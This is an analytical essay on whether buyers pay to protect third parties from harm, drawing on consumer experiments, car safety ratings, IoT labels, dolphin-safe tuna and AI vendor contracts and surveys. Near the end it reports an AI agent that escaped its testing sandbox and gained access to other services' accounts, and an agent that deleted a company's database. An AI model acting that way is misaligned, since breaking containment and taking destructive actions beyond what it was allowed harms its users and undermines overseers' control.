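People who overestimate their effect don't always do less harm. Someone who buys second-hand clothes may buy more because she believes she is harming nobody. But if the supply of used clothes is fixed, each garment she takes sends another shopper to buy a new one. In the model, a mixture of people who understand this and people who don't can do more harm than a population made up entirely of either. Kaufmann, Kornemann and Kőszegi's *Social Responsibility in Secondary Markets* likewise warns that the option of buying used goods can increase responsible consumers'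 demand.

### The pleasure of giving

The reasoning in that model matters only to people who care about results. The warm glow that a shopper may get from a Fair Trade label is a different motive, which James Andreoni put into a model in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990). In it, a person's satisfaction depends on three quantities:

*U(x, G, g)*

Here *x* is what she consumes, *G* is the total that everyone gives to the cause, and *g* is her own gift. Suppose the government taxes her a dollar and gives it to the cause. If she cared only about *x* and *G*, she would cut her own gift by a dollar, which would leave *x* and *G* unchanged. If she also gets a warm glow from *g*, she would cut it by less.

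The warm glow of giving comes from the gift and not from its results, so it could produce scope insensitivity, where people pay about the same to prevent a small harm as a much larger one. In the best-known example, a survey published in 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for saving 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. No one had to pay, so the amounts mean little, but flattery alone doesn't explain why people would offer about the same for a hundred times as many birds.

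Experiments with real purchases show a similar but milder effect. Engelmann and colleagues describe one in which buyers chose the firm with the larger charitable donation only if the price difference was negligible. In another, the seller stated the donation as a percentage of the price, which made the amount harder to work out. If the donation was large enough, buyers paid more than they did without one, possibly because they overestimated how much the charity would get. The students in Barcelona who bought more from the ethical producer when they didn't know how much its ethical standard cost may have made the same mistake.

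Kaufmann and colleagues found that warm glow was a minority motive. They asked people how much they would pay to reduce their own contribution to a harm, both when this would reduce the total harm and when it would not. Half would pay only if it reduced the total, and 19% would pay the same either way. These answers are hypothetical, and comparing the two cases in a survey makes people think about results more than shopping in a supermarket does. The motive also depended on the cause. Among people who would pay something, 16% defended the act regardless of its results when the issue was animal welfare, but only 0.5% did when it was workers' wages.

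*On the scope of externalities in experimental markets* (Bartling, Valero and Weber, 2019) compared markets in which the harm from a product fell on one participant with markets in which the same total harm was divided among many. People's willingness to avoid the harm was "only slightly affected", according to the summary in FORRT's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in an online collection of replications. This is mildly encouraging for AI safety, where each possible victim may face a tiny loss. But it doesn't show that people would pay more to prevent a larger total harm, as they would need to for the gravest AI risks.

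### Do markets weaken concern for others?

The explanations so far assume that trading doesn't change the buyer's values. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested whether trading makes people care less. Participants could take money and let the researchers kill a healthy laboratory mouse, or refuse and save it. Of those deciding alone, 46% accepted €10. When a buyer and a seller bargained over the mouse's life, 72% of sellers were willing to trade for €10 or less, and with several buyers and sellers, 76% were.

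Legal Planet's *On our reading list market framing and morality* (2013) reports that the sellers' price in the larger market was only about €5. Prices and willingness to trade didn't shift in the same way when participants traded a morally neutral good, credit at a local store, so the effect was not just the usual result of competition.

Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. Friedrich Breyer and Joachim Weimann (2015) interpreted the data differently, and much of the later work has looked for explanations in which people's values don't change. A seller who shares the decision with a buyer may feel less responsible. A seller among many may think someone else will trade if he doesn't, or see others trading and decide it must be acceptable. Falk and Szech themselves considered some of these possibilities. Someone who behaves worse for such reasons may care as much about mice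 as before, and might behave differently if he knew the outcome depended on him alone.

Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, set up a market closer to ordinary shopping. Firms could make a product cheaply and harm a third party, or spend more to reduce the harm. Many buyers and firms in Switzerland kept choosing the responsible product, and it sold at a premium. Engelmann and colleagues report that the study found a lasting preference for it in China too. In an earlier version, Bartling and Weber (2013) reported that neither more competition between sellers nor limited information for buyers made much difference. People behaved slightly less fairly in the market than when they made comparable decisions on their own.

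That is a much smaller decline than in the mouse experiment. One reason may be that participants in Bartling's market could buy a harmless version, whereas someone who wanted to spare the mouse had to give up the trade. AI customers usually have an alternative too, because they can choose another developer. On this evidence, markets may weaken concern for third parties a little, but they don't remove it.

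People may also behave well in laboratories because they know researchers are watching. Engelmann and colleagues tested whether the same people were generous in the laboratory and outside it. A few days before the experiment, they offered each of their 144 participants free chocolate, by email or on a recruitment day. Participants could choose a 100-gram Fair Trade bar or a larger amount of conventional chocolate, either one or two 125-gram bars.

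The participants then played a market game in groups of four, with one consumer, two firms and one worker. The consumer could buy up to ten units of an imaginary product in each of 20 rounds. Each firm set a price and a wage, and the worker earned the wage on every unit sold. If everyone cared only about money, the worker would earn nothing. Afterwards, the researchers used real sales to measure how much more each person would pay for Fair Trade chocolate than for conventional chocolate.

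| Behaviour of the 36 consumers | Chose Fair Trade bar beforehand (23) | Chose conventional bar (13) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra amount they would pay for Fair Trade chocolate | 31 cents | 2 cents |
| Share of units bought from the firm with higher wage and price | 27% | 11% |
| Rounds in which they bought most from that firm | 20% | 4% |

The last two rows cover only rounds in which one firm offered both a higher wage and a higher price than the other. In the laboratory, people who had chosen Fair Trade chocolate were clearly more generous to a worker. With only 36 consumers, the sizes of these differences are uncertain, but all three measures differ in the same direction. Consumers were also less likely to choose the high-wage firm as the price difference grew, but they responded less strongly and less consistently to the wage difference. This is the pattern we would expect if buyers were scope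 insensitive, responding more to the extra price than to how much the worker gains.

### Is the gap real?

Some of the gap between what people say they will pay and what they pay is measurement error. Some shops didn't stock Fair Trade coffee, and Berberyan and colleagues point out that many studies never checked whether their own participants paid less than they said they would. Engelmann and colleagues followed the same people from a free chocolate bar to a market game and a real sale, and found that they behaved fairly consistently.

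In the theory of responsible buyers, a clean product can fail to earn a premium even when every buyer cares. If this is right, poor sales are weak evidence of selfishness. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that observers may still infer selfishness from them and so underestimate public support for regulation.

Obstacles that keep people from acting on their concern can't fully explain the gap, though. Most of the obstacles that people blame in real shops were missing from Engelmann's market game. The consumer saw each firm's price and wage, both firms were always available, and she was the only buyer, so nobody could offset her choice. Even so, people who had picked Fair Trade chocolate bought only 27% of their units from the better-paying firm when it was more expensive. Some may have thought that too much of the extra price would go to the firm instead of the worker.

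This fits a modest but positive weight on other people's losses. It also limits what a safety rating can do, because better information would help with only some causes of the gap. A credible independent certifier can reduce distrust, and information that people can't miss can reach those who avoid looking for it. In Dana's experiment, nearly half the students didn't press a free button to get the information, so a rating on the page where a company buys its AI system should do more than a report on the developer's website.

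A buyer who thinks she is too small to matter might change her mind if she learned that small buyers do have an effect on average, but one who correctly expects others to offset her choice has no mistaken belief to correct. Telling buyers how much harm their money prevents could help them spend it where it does the most good, but some might pay less once they saw how little the extra price achieved. Telling buyers what others do may also strengthen the social pressure that Berberyan and colleagues found important. They cite an experiment in which hotel guests saved more energy after reading that other guests were taking part than after reading an ordinary environmental message.

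A label can't make protecting strangers more affordable or give the buyer a personal benefit. Personal benefit was the other difference between Germans who acted on their ethical attitudes and those who didn't, and buyers get none from protection against harm that falls entirely on third parties.

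## Do buyers respond differently when they are the ones at risk?

Fair Trade coffee protects farmers but doesn't make the shopper safer, so we can't use it to learn whether shoppers would pay more to protect themselves. A better comparison uses products that can protect both the buyer and other people. A car can protect the people inside it and the people it might hit. A web camera can leak its owner's video or be used in an attack on a stranger's website. If buyers pay more to protect themselves but not to protect others, that would be fairly direct evidence for the claim about safety ratings.

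If buyers pay more to protect themselves than to protect third parties, the difference could still have causes other than who is harmed. Buyers may see one harm and miss the other, one harm may be much larger, or one protection may cost more. No single product rules out all of these causes, so it helps to compare several.

### Inside the car and outside it

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers founded in 1959, crash-tests new cars and gives the best ones a Top Safety Pick award. Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, measured how the award affected new-car sales in Texas from 2014 to 2019. Safe cars may sell well for other reasons, such as being better built, so they used changes in the institute's criteria from year to year to isolate the award's effect. A car with the same test results could win under one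 year's criteria and miss out under the next year's, and they attributed the difference in sales to the award.

A safety award raised demand for a car model by about 11%, partly because dealers and manufacturers advertise the award. The Fair Trade label raised demand for coffee by almost exactly the same percentage when the price stayed the same, so the percentage alone doesn't show that people care more about their own safety. The sums of money are very different, though. If car buyers were as sensitive to price as the coffee shoppers, an 11% rise in demand would match a discount of nearly 3%, or about $800 on a $30,000 car. The matching discount for the coffee was 29 cents a pound.

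The award mostly concerns the people inside the car. The danger to people in other cars depends heavily on the car's weight, which the institute's ratings leave out. In *Pounds that Kill*, Anderson and Auffhammer (2011) studied police records of crashes in eight American states and found that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the chance of a death in the struck vehicle by 47%. When two vehicles of equal weight collided, their weight did not predict deaths, which suggests that the result is not explained by drivers of heavy vehicles crashing harder. In the published version, Anderson and Auffhammer estimate the total accident cost to others at $136 billion a year.

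A heavier vehicle is safer for its own occupants but more dangerous to everyone else, so buyers who want to protect themselves have a reason to choose one. Anderson and Auffhammer call this an arms race. *The "Arms Race" on American Roads* estimates that replacing cars with light trucks (pickups, vans and SUVs) causes 3,700 more crashes a year that kill pedestrians, cyclists or people in smaller vehicles, while preventing only 1,400 that would kill the trucks' occupants. Li (2012), in *Traffic Safety and Vehicle Choice*, attributes 12% of the new light trucks sold in 2006 to the arms race.

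No rating covers the danger a vehicle poses to others, but someone who buys a heavy truck because it would come off better in a crash can work out that the other car would come off worse. The size of the harm explains the purchase better than ignorance does. Li puts the accident cost that one light truck imposes on other people at $2,444 over its lifetime. A buyer who weighed strangers' losses at 5 cents on the dollar, like the manager choosing between two AI systems, would count that as $122, which is too little to put many people off a truck. Sales of heavy vehicles therefore show that buyers care less about other people's losses than their own, but can't show that they don't care at all.

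The law makes drivers pay for little of the harm they cause others. Anderson and Auffhammer point out that a driver is liable only if she was negligent, and that few people could pay for a death anyway. When the US Department of Transportation valued a life at $5.8 million, most states required drivers to carry no more than $25,000 of insurance for each person injured.

Better information could even make this worse. A rating that took weight into account would describe a buyer's own risk more accurately, but Duong and Scott calculate that it would also push people towards heavier cars. For every 100 pounds the average vehicle on the road gained, buyers would choose one 7 pounds heavier. The immediate cost in deaths could reach $215 million. The direction of the effect is more believable than these figures, which are shaky because one of the models behind them implies the impossible result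 that an award lowers the chance of a death by 160%.

European ratings allow a closer comparison because they also covered pedestrians. Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars, used to give each model separate stars for protecting adult occupants, children and pedestrians. Anyone who looked up one score could see the others. When the tests began, the average car got two stars for protecting its occupants, according to the road safety group ETSC, and by 2008, 90% of the new cars tested got four or five. ETSC credits both stricter legal minimums and carmakers' efforts to meet demand for safer cars.

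Cars scored far lower for protecting pedestrians than for protecting adult occupants. What Car?'s *Euro NCAP changes crash ratings* reported that 67% of the cars tested in the previous year had only two stars for pedestrian protection, and carsales reported that none had four. Euro NCAP attributed this to many manufacturers pursuing high adult scores to attract buyers and skimping on the rest.

The programme then stopped relying on buyers to look at the pedestrian score. Euro NCAP (2008) set out a single rating of one to five stars that combined adults, children, pedestrians and crash-avoidance technology, and a car needed a minimum pedestrian score to earn all five. That minimum rose from 25% in 2009 to 40% in 2010 (Euro NCAP, 2010). In the 2009 tests, the Audi A4 scored 93% for adults and 39% for pedestrians, and the Chevrolet Cruze scored 96% and 34%, so both met that year's pedestrian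 minimum but would have missed the 2010 one.

This is direct evidence of what carmakers thought buyers wanted, but only indirect evidence of what buyers wanted. Pedestrian protection may also have been harder to build in. Still, carmakers stand to lose a lot of money if they misjudge their customers, and for about a decade most of them guessed that high pedestrian safety ratings would not sell cars.

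### Cars that would sacrifice their passenger

When people buy a car, they weigh safety together with price, looks and brand. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) separates safety from these other factors by using imaginary cars. In its scenario, a self-driving car is about to hit several pedestrians and can spare them only by swerving and killing its own passenger. The study asked people whether the car should swerve and whether they would buy a car that did.

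They ran six online surveys between June and November 2015, with Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid 25 cents each.

| Survey | Participants | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Sacrificing one passenger is more moral than killing ten pedestrians | 76% agreed |
| 2 | 451 | Sacrificing one passenger to save a single pedestrian | 23% approved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely they were to buy each car, out of 100, with a relative on board | Car that protects passengers: 50. Car that minimises deaths: 19 |
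| 4 | 267 | Points, out of 100, for a car that kills its passenger to save ten people | For morality: 50. For other people's cars: 50. For their own purchase: 33 |
| 5 | 376 | Whether the law should enforce such sacrifices | Average agreement below 50 out of 100 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | How likely they were to buy a self-driving car, out of 100 | Without such a law: 59. With it: 21 |

Survey respondents thought it was right for a self-driving car to sacrifice its passengers to save more people, and they were happy for others to drive such a car. But they wanted their own car to protect its passengers.

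This comparison controls for the rival explanations better than real car sales do, because the questions described both cars equally clearly, neither car had a price, and the harm to strangers was larger than the harm to the buyer. In the third survey, the protective car saved the respondent and a relative by killing 10 or 20 pedestrians. Someone who chose that car would be counting a stranger's life as less than a fifth of her own or her relative's, and less than a tenth where 20 people died.

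Whether a relative is in the car matters a good deal. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) reexamined the survey results and pointed out that respondents who imagined themselves alone in the car slightly preferred the one that minimised deaths. Cars carry fewer than 1.5 people on average, so people make most trips alone. On this reading, people are more willing to risk themselves for strangers than to risk their families, and "harm to the buyer" has to include harm to people she loves. A full car would also face the dilemma less often, because sacrificing its passengers saves lives only when more pedestrians than passengers are in danger.

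Nobody in these surveys bought anything, and *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) warns against drawing early conclusions from such answers because they may not reflect the real situation. Bonnefon and colleagues note that Mechanical Turk workers don't necessarily represent the American population, that their scenarios left out uncertainty about who would die, and that early attitudes toward a new public issue may not last. But social desirability bias would lead respondents to overstate their interest in the self-sacrificing car, so their preference for the protective one may be stronger than they admitted.

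In the last two surveys, people wanted neither to buy self-driving cars that minimise deaths nor to have the law require them. This also goes against a hope from the theory of responsible buyers, that people who won't pay for a cleaner product might still vote to require one. Bonnefon and colleagues worry that such a law could lead to more deaths if it put people off self-driving cars that would have prevented many ordinary accidents.

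### Cameras that attack strangers

Buyers of internet-connected devices (the "internet of things", or IoT) will pay for their own security when a label shows it. *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, by Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues, tested this with 180 participants, using real incentives that made it in their interest to choose what they actually preferred. Participants chose between discount offers on devices with different security labels. In an example from Duke Today's *Smart Devices* (2023), one coupon took $15 off a smart speaker with automatic security updates, and the other took $35 off a speaker with none. People were willing to pay up to 50% more for devices with reassuring labels than for devices with no label.

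That figure is a maximum, so it isn't strictly comparable with the coffee shoppers' average valuation of the Fair Trade label, which was about 2.5% of the price, but the difference is still very large. In a separate choice experiment, *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*, participants were also more likely to choose a device with a label than one without, unless the label implied that the security was weak.

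The other kind of harm became famous in autumn 2016, when malicious software called Mirai took over large numbers of badly protected cameras and video recorders and used them to flood websites with traffic. The victims included the security journalist Brian Krebs and Dyn, a company that helped browsers find many of the biggest websites. R Street (2017), an American think tank, discusses Mirai as a case of market failure, as does the security expert Bruce Schneier in *We Need to Save the Internet from the Internet of Things*. Schneier argues that the owners of the hijacked devices didn't care because the devices were cheap and still worked, and the owners didn't know Krebs. He argues that the sellers didn't care either, because they had moved on to newer models and their customers had only asked about features and price.

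Schneier (2016) repeated the argument after the attack on Dyn and added that owners could not even tell that their devices had taken part. This weakens the case that buyers are indifferent, because an owner who doesn't know that her camera helped knock out a website has had no chance to show whether she minds. Price also matters. Many of the devices come from makers who lack security experts because, as Schneier puts it, the market won't stand for the extra cost. Mirai shows that buyers did nothing to prevent a harm to strangers that they could not see, but buyers ignore invisible harms to themselves too. They might have behaved differently if a label beside the price had shown which cameras strangers could use in attacks.

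### When people saw the harm

Americans who bought canned tuna did see the harm. In the eastern Pacific, dolphins often swim with large yellowfin tuna, and fishing crews used to catch the tuna by surrounding the dolphins with nets. The American fleet killed an average of more than 100,000 dolphins a year between 1960 and 1972. In the late 1980s, national television showed a video of dolphins dying in the nets, and campaigners called for a boycott. The three largest canners announced in April 1990 that their tuna would be dolphin-safe.

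*Can Eco-Labels Tune a Market?* (Teisl, Roe and Hicks, 2002) compares monthly sales of tuna with those of other canned seafood, canned red meat and luncheon meat in 3,000 supermarkets from 1988 to 1995. In the three months after the video, tuna's share of spending on these products fell by about 0.7 percentage points. The dolphin-safe label then brought some buyers back, and by December 1995 tuna's share was roughly 1% higher than it would have been without the label.

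Tuna sales are a counterexample, since they both rose and fell because of harm to dolphins that no shopper would ever meet. The new tuna was no better to eat, since crews that avoided dolphins caught smaller fish less suited to canning. Sales changed slowly, which may be why two earlier studies, with only 30 months of data after the label appeared, found no effect.

Buyers also placed a small value on the dolphin-safe label. Teisl and colleagues estimate that it was worth between half a cent and a cent and a half a month to the average household, or $6 million to $15 million a year across the country. Shoppers did not have to choose between a dolphin-safe can and a cheaper ordinary one, because the big canners all switched at once, and the top three had 84% of the market, according to the USDA Economic Research Service. Shoppers could only choose between tuna and other foods, such as luncheon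 meat.

A few large firms that feared for their reputation did more for dolphins than any premium paid by shoppers. This resembles an exception in Kaufmann and colleagues' theory of responsible buyers, where a purchase counts for more if it influences what a firm does next. It worked because television footage of the harm was compelling and the firms could fix the problem at a cost they were willing to bear. Once a label is popular, sellers may also use it where it means little. Almost all canned tuna in Britain carries a dolphin-safe label, although nearly all of it is skipjack, which isn't involved in the dolphin problem. Brown suggests that the British scheme may be more of a marketing ploy than a response to consumer pressure.

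Buyers can respond to a harm that is made visible, even without a scandal. In the choice experiment *Consumers' willingness to pay for sustainable mobile phones*, an environmental grade in traffic-light colours raised what people would pay for a phone, and they especially liked phones graded A or B. Participants spent no money, and they may have taken a good grade as a sign that a phone would last. Still, the result suggests that buyers overlook some harms because nobody has presented them in a form that is easy to compare.

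### Choosing an AI assistant

The choice experiment that comes closest to testing the claim on AI also treats energy use as the harm to others. *Consumers Are Willing to Pay a Price for Explainable* (König, Wurster and Siewert, 2021) asked more than 1,000 Germans to choose between versions of a personal AI assistant that differed in how much energy they used and whether users could see how the assistant reached its results (explainability). Explainability mainly helps the user, while saving energy helps everyone and gives the user only a very small share of the benefit.

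Respondents hardly cared about energy efficiency. They valued explainability, but minor costs were enough to cancel out its appeal. König and colleagues concluded that consumer demand was unlikely to bring about explainable and environmentally sustainable AI, and that regulation would be needed.

The difference is in the direction the claim predicts, and poor visibility probably does not explain it, because energy efficiency was one of the features respondents were choosing between. The small size of the harm is harder to rule out as an explanation. One person's assistant uses little electricity, so someone who minded the damage as much as if it were her own might still pay almost nothing to avoid it. The low value that Germans put on energy efficiency is therefore consistent with selfish buyers and with conscientious ones who had worked out how small the harm was. The phone buyers did take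 an environmental grade into account, perhaps because a phone seems to do more damage than software, or because a coloured letter is easier to judge.

Buyers don't always pay readily for features that benefit them. They placed only a modest value on explainability, even though the user gets most of the benefit. In the 2026 experiment on AI assistant plans, users would pay almost four times as much to avoid human review of their conversations as to keep their data out of training, though both features protect the payer. Some buyers probably find it easier to picture a stranger reading their messages than a model learning from them.

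Energy use is also a mild stand-in for the harms AI safety ratings would cover. A more direct experiment would offer people two equally capable assistants, one of which more readily helps fraudsters write to strangers. Researchers would state that difference as plainly as the price and measure how much more people would pay for the safer one.

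## Which AI harms come back to the buyer?

Until someone runs that experiment, the best evidence on what AI buyers want is the contracts companies sign, the limits they put on their own AI systems, and the risks they tell survey researchers they worry about. To interpret that evidence, we need to know how each kind of harm reaches the company.

Some harms hit the buyer directly, as when PocketOS lost its database. Others hit someone else first and come back to the buyer later, through a lawsuit, a fine or a client who leaves. For a company that cares only about money, what matters is

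*cost to the buyer = harm to the buyer + (harm to others × share that comes back)*

The share of a harm that comes back to the buyer is 0 if the victims can't trace the harm or can't make the buyer pay, and 1 if the buyer bears their whole loss. It can exceed 1, because legal fees and bad publicity may cost more than the harm itself.

A buyer may choose a safer system even if only a fraction of outsiders' losses come back to it. The manager in the earlier example turned down system B, which cost $50,000 more and would have prevented $30,000 of harm to her company and $70,000 of harm to outsiders. If 30% of the outsiders' losses came back to her company, B would save the company $51,000, and she would buy it.

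### Wrong answers

When an AI system gives a wrong answer, the company that relied on it is often the first to suffer, because it either has to redo the work or acts on the mistake. In McKinsey's 2025 survey of companies, reported in CX Today's *McKinsey’s State Of AI*, 51% had experienced at least one negative consequence from AI. Inaccuracy was the most common, at 30%.

Buyers therefore have a selfish reason to want accurate systems, and public test results can help them choose one. The software company Vectara runs a public leaderboard of how often AI models add false information when they summarise news articles. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists rates of 1.8% to 5.4% for 15 of the best models. Stanford HAI says that tests of factual accuracy are maturing as demand grows for AI in law and medicine.

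Tests of the harm that models could do to other people are less developed. Stanford HAI looked at which results the developers of seven well-known models had published, and found few for bias or resistance to harmful requests. This fits the claim that buyers learn mainly about their own risks from the market, but another possible explanation is that fairness is harder to score than accuracy because it depends on context. The developers also published few scores on SimpleQA, a test of factual accuracy, so buyers who want to compare accuracy depend largely on outsiders such as Vectara.

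Sellers give customers less help when an answer turns out to be wrong. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* make the customer responsible for judging whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it first. The customer must also warn its users not to rely on factual claims without checking them. If a wrong answer harms one of those users, any complaint will most likely be against the customer, as the organisation that deployed the model.

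British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying his ticket, even if he had already travelled. But the airline did not give the reduction after the trip, and it refused to refund the difference. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

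The tribunal rejected that argument and held Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or about C$812 with interest and fees. The chatbot's reply had included a link to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada didn't explain how the chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it in 2022, so it may have had little in common with current systems. The same reasoning would apply to them, although the tribunal hears small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts.

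Moffatt was a third party to the sale of the chatbot, but he was also Air Canada's customer. He knew who had misled him, and he could bring a claim cheaply. Most people who lose a few hundred dollars to a chatbot probably won't bother. Suppose a chatbot costs 1,000 passengers $650 each, and ten of them sue and win. The airline pays $6,500 in damages on a $650,000 loss, or 1%. Some of the other passengers may fly with a competitor next time, and the press may cover the story, as it did with Moffatt's. The airline could easily lose more from these than from the damages.

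### Leaked data

A company that gives an AI system its source code or plans risks the seller learning from them. Sellers have responded with contractual promises. By default, OpenAI does not use business customers' content to develop or improve its services, but its terms for individual users allow this unless they opt out. Anthropic (2024) agreed not to train on the content of customers who used its model Claude through Google's cloud service. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let customers choose to share their data for training.

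Contracts are better evidence than surveys, because the sellers give up data they could otherwise have used. The difference between business and individual terms also fits what each group has to lose. In the experiment on AI assistant plans, individual users would pay only a little to keep their data out of training, while a company's trade secrets may be worth a great deal. But the contracts don't show what business customers would have paid for this protection, since they don't pay for it separately.

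Under the same service terms, Anthropic may designate some of its models as "covered models" and store customers' inputs and outputs for safety reviews when they use those models. Such reviews could catch someone using a model to harm other people, but they also make the service less private for everyone else. A buyer who cares mainly about confidentiality would probably prefer a model without these reviews, even if no person reads the data.

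More buyers also report checking AI tools before they use them. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier, although that process could be anything from a thorough test to a form. According to FM magazine's *AI vulnerabilities emerge as fastest-growing cyber risk*, 30% of chief executives named data leaks as their main security concern about generative AI, more than named any other.

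Companies sometimes buy AI tools despite worrying about data risks. Cybersecurity Dive reported that three-quarters of senior leaders at large corporations told the consultancy KPMG they were worried about the cybersecurity and privacy risks of AI tools. The article noted that this was at odds with how quickly businesses were adopting them. So the attitude-behaviour gap may also exist for risks to the buyer, though a company can reasonably worry about a risk and still decide that the product is worth buying.

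### Agents that damage the buyer's own systems

An AI agent may act on a mistake before anyone notices it. The buyer can immediately lose records and hours of business operation. A deleted database is also harder to overlook than a wrong answer.

It is not always clear who should pay. An article in the National Law Review discusses an agent that reportedly escaped from its sandbox, an isolated environment for testing, and gained access to accounts on several other services. In one case, it got in through faulty code that a customer of the platform had published, rather than by breaking into the company that ran the platform. A customer's mistakes can therefore contribute to the damage, which makes it harder to recover the loss from a seller.

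The article advises buyers to ask for contracts that limit what an agent may do without approval, require the seller to report incidents, and prevent the seller from disclaiming responsibility for unauthorised actions. This may mean that sellers don't routinely offer such terms, but the article gives no figures on how many do.

In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report that 32% of respondents to McKinsey's latest survey worked for organisations that had decided against buying a software product or feature because they could build it with AI coding agents. If that software corrupts a company's records, the company has no supplier to complain to except the maker of the coding agent, whose terms may make the customer responsible for checking the output.

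Companies mostly protect themselves by restricting what their agents can do. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) describes a survey of 500 large companies by the IT company Infosys and HfS Research. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents performed simple, rules-based tasks. Only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data, and only 16% thought their security systems could readily handle threats specific to agents. These restrictions make agents less useful, since an agent limited to a script saves less work than one that can handle a whole task.

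A security executive quoted in the article recommended using several specialised agents instead of one with access to everything, to limit the damage from a wrong decision. The head of an engineering firm thought most companies should use weaker, cheaper models for now. For a company that takes his advice, the safer choice is also cheaper, so it never has to decide how much extra to pay for safety.

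Buyers can restrict what an AI agent does instead of choosing a safer model. If an agent can't delete anything without a person's approval, the buyer loses less by choosing a model that tends to delete things. The buyer may therefore care a great deal about the harm and still give little weight to a model's safety rating.

Companies also withdraw AI agents that go wrong. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports a survey of more than 2,500 business leaders, 74% of whom said they had shut down or rolled back a customer-service agent. The leading reasons were exposure of customers' data (31%), false answers or damage to the brand (22%), and the lack of a way to audit what the agent had done (16%). The figures need some caution because Sinch, which commissioned the survey, sells communications services and argues that suppliers like itself should provide much of the safety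 equipment. Still, pulling a working product takes more commitment than expressing concern about it. The leaders also remained interested in AI, since 98% said they were increasing their investment this year.

### Copyright claims and fines

If an AI system closely imitates an artist's picture, the artist is also a third party, but copyright law allows her to sue the company that published the imitation. A company that uses AI to write advertisements or software therefore risks being sued for harming someone else.

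Some sellers have offered to take over this risk. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) extend its indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses or legal costs, to claims that a business customer's use of an output infringes someone's intellectual property. The indemnity doesn't apply if the customer knew or should have known the output was likely to infringe. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* describes similar exclusions in Anthropic's terms, such as for outputs the customer has modified or combined with other material. Users of free versions generally don't get this protection.

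An indemnity for copyright claims doesn't help a company whose chatbot has misstated its refund policy. Sellers probably treat the two risks differently because they have more control over copyright risk, which depends partly on their training data and filters. Whether a wrong answer does harm depends largely on how the customer uses it. If sellers paid for every error, customers would also have less reason to check the output.

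Copyright indemnities move the cost of infringement claims from the buyer to the seller. A well-protected buyer has little reason to check how often a model copies other people's work, but the seller has a reason to make it copy less. The indemnity could therefore reduce harm to artists even if no buyer cares about it, as long as artists notice the copying and sue.

Regulators can impose a cost on the buyer even when no victim sues. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, they can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover for the most serious breaches. Stanford HAI reports that 60% of organisations said the GDPR had influenced their decisions about responsible AI, and 43% said the EU AI Act had. The share that said no regulation or standard had influenced them fell from 17% to 12% in a year.

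In response, companies have adopted formal procedures. More than a third of organisations said that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, had influenced them. The share with no policies on responsible AI fell from 24% to 11% in a year. But a written policy costs little, and a company can adopt one mainly to show a regulator that it tried.

### What companies say they are working on

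If buyers care mostly about harms that reach them, we would expect companies to rank those harms highest. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports a survey of roughly 500 organisations, conducted in December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents were people responsible for AI governance, risk or investment. Inaccuracy was a highly relevant risk for 74% of them, and cybersecurity for 72%. Stanford HAI, which worked with McKinsey on the survey, published the full list.

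| Risk | Consider it relevant | Actively work to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% |
| Intellectual property infringement | 51% | 40% |
| Unintended actions by AI systems | 44% | 29% |
| Damage to the organisation's reputation | 37% | 29% |
| Explainability | 36% | 23% |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% |
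| Misuse of resources | 27% | 18% |
| Loss of jobs | 16% | 11% |
| Environmental impact | 14% | 6% |
| National security | 12% | 6% |
| Physical safety | 7% | 5% |
| Political stability | 4% | 3% |

The top five risks can all cost the company money through its own losses, a lawsuit or a fine. The risks at the bottom would mostly harm other people. The gap also widened during the year, as the share of organisations working on inaccuracy rose by 16 percentage points and the share working on fairness fell by 7.

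These are stated priorities, and nobody in the survey had to choose between a safer system and a cheaper one. People whose job is to manage AI risk are also likely to take it more seriously than the colleagues who sign the contracts. Companies do spend money on these risks. Stanford HAI reports that 41% of organisations with revenue of at least $30 billion expected to invest $25 million or more in responsible AI. But that money covers staff, technical systems and legal advice for every kind of risk, so we can't tell from it how much they would pay to protect outsiders.

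A low score also doesn't prove that a company is indifferent. A hotel chain that uses AI to answer booking questions may think, probably correctly, that its chatbot has nothing to do with national security. We can allow for this by counting, for each risk, only the companies that consider it relevant. Assuming that companies only work on risks they consider relevant, nearly all of these companies act on inaccuracy, about 85% on cybersecurity, half on national security, and 43% on environmental impact.

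The pattern is less clear in the middle of the list. About 73% of the companies that consider fairness relevant are working on it, compared with 66% for unintended actions by AI systems, even though such actions can do great damage to the company itself. Companies may not yet know how to control their agents. McKinsey found that gaps in knowledge and training were the most common obstacle to responsible AI, affecting nearly 60% of respondents.

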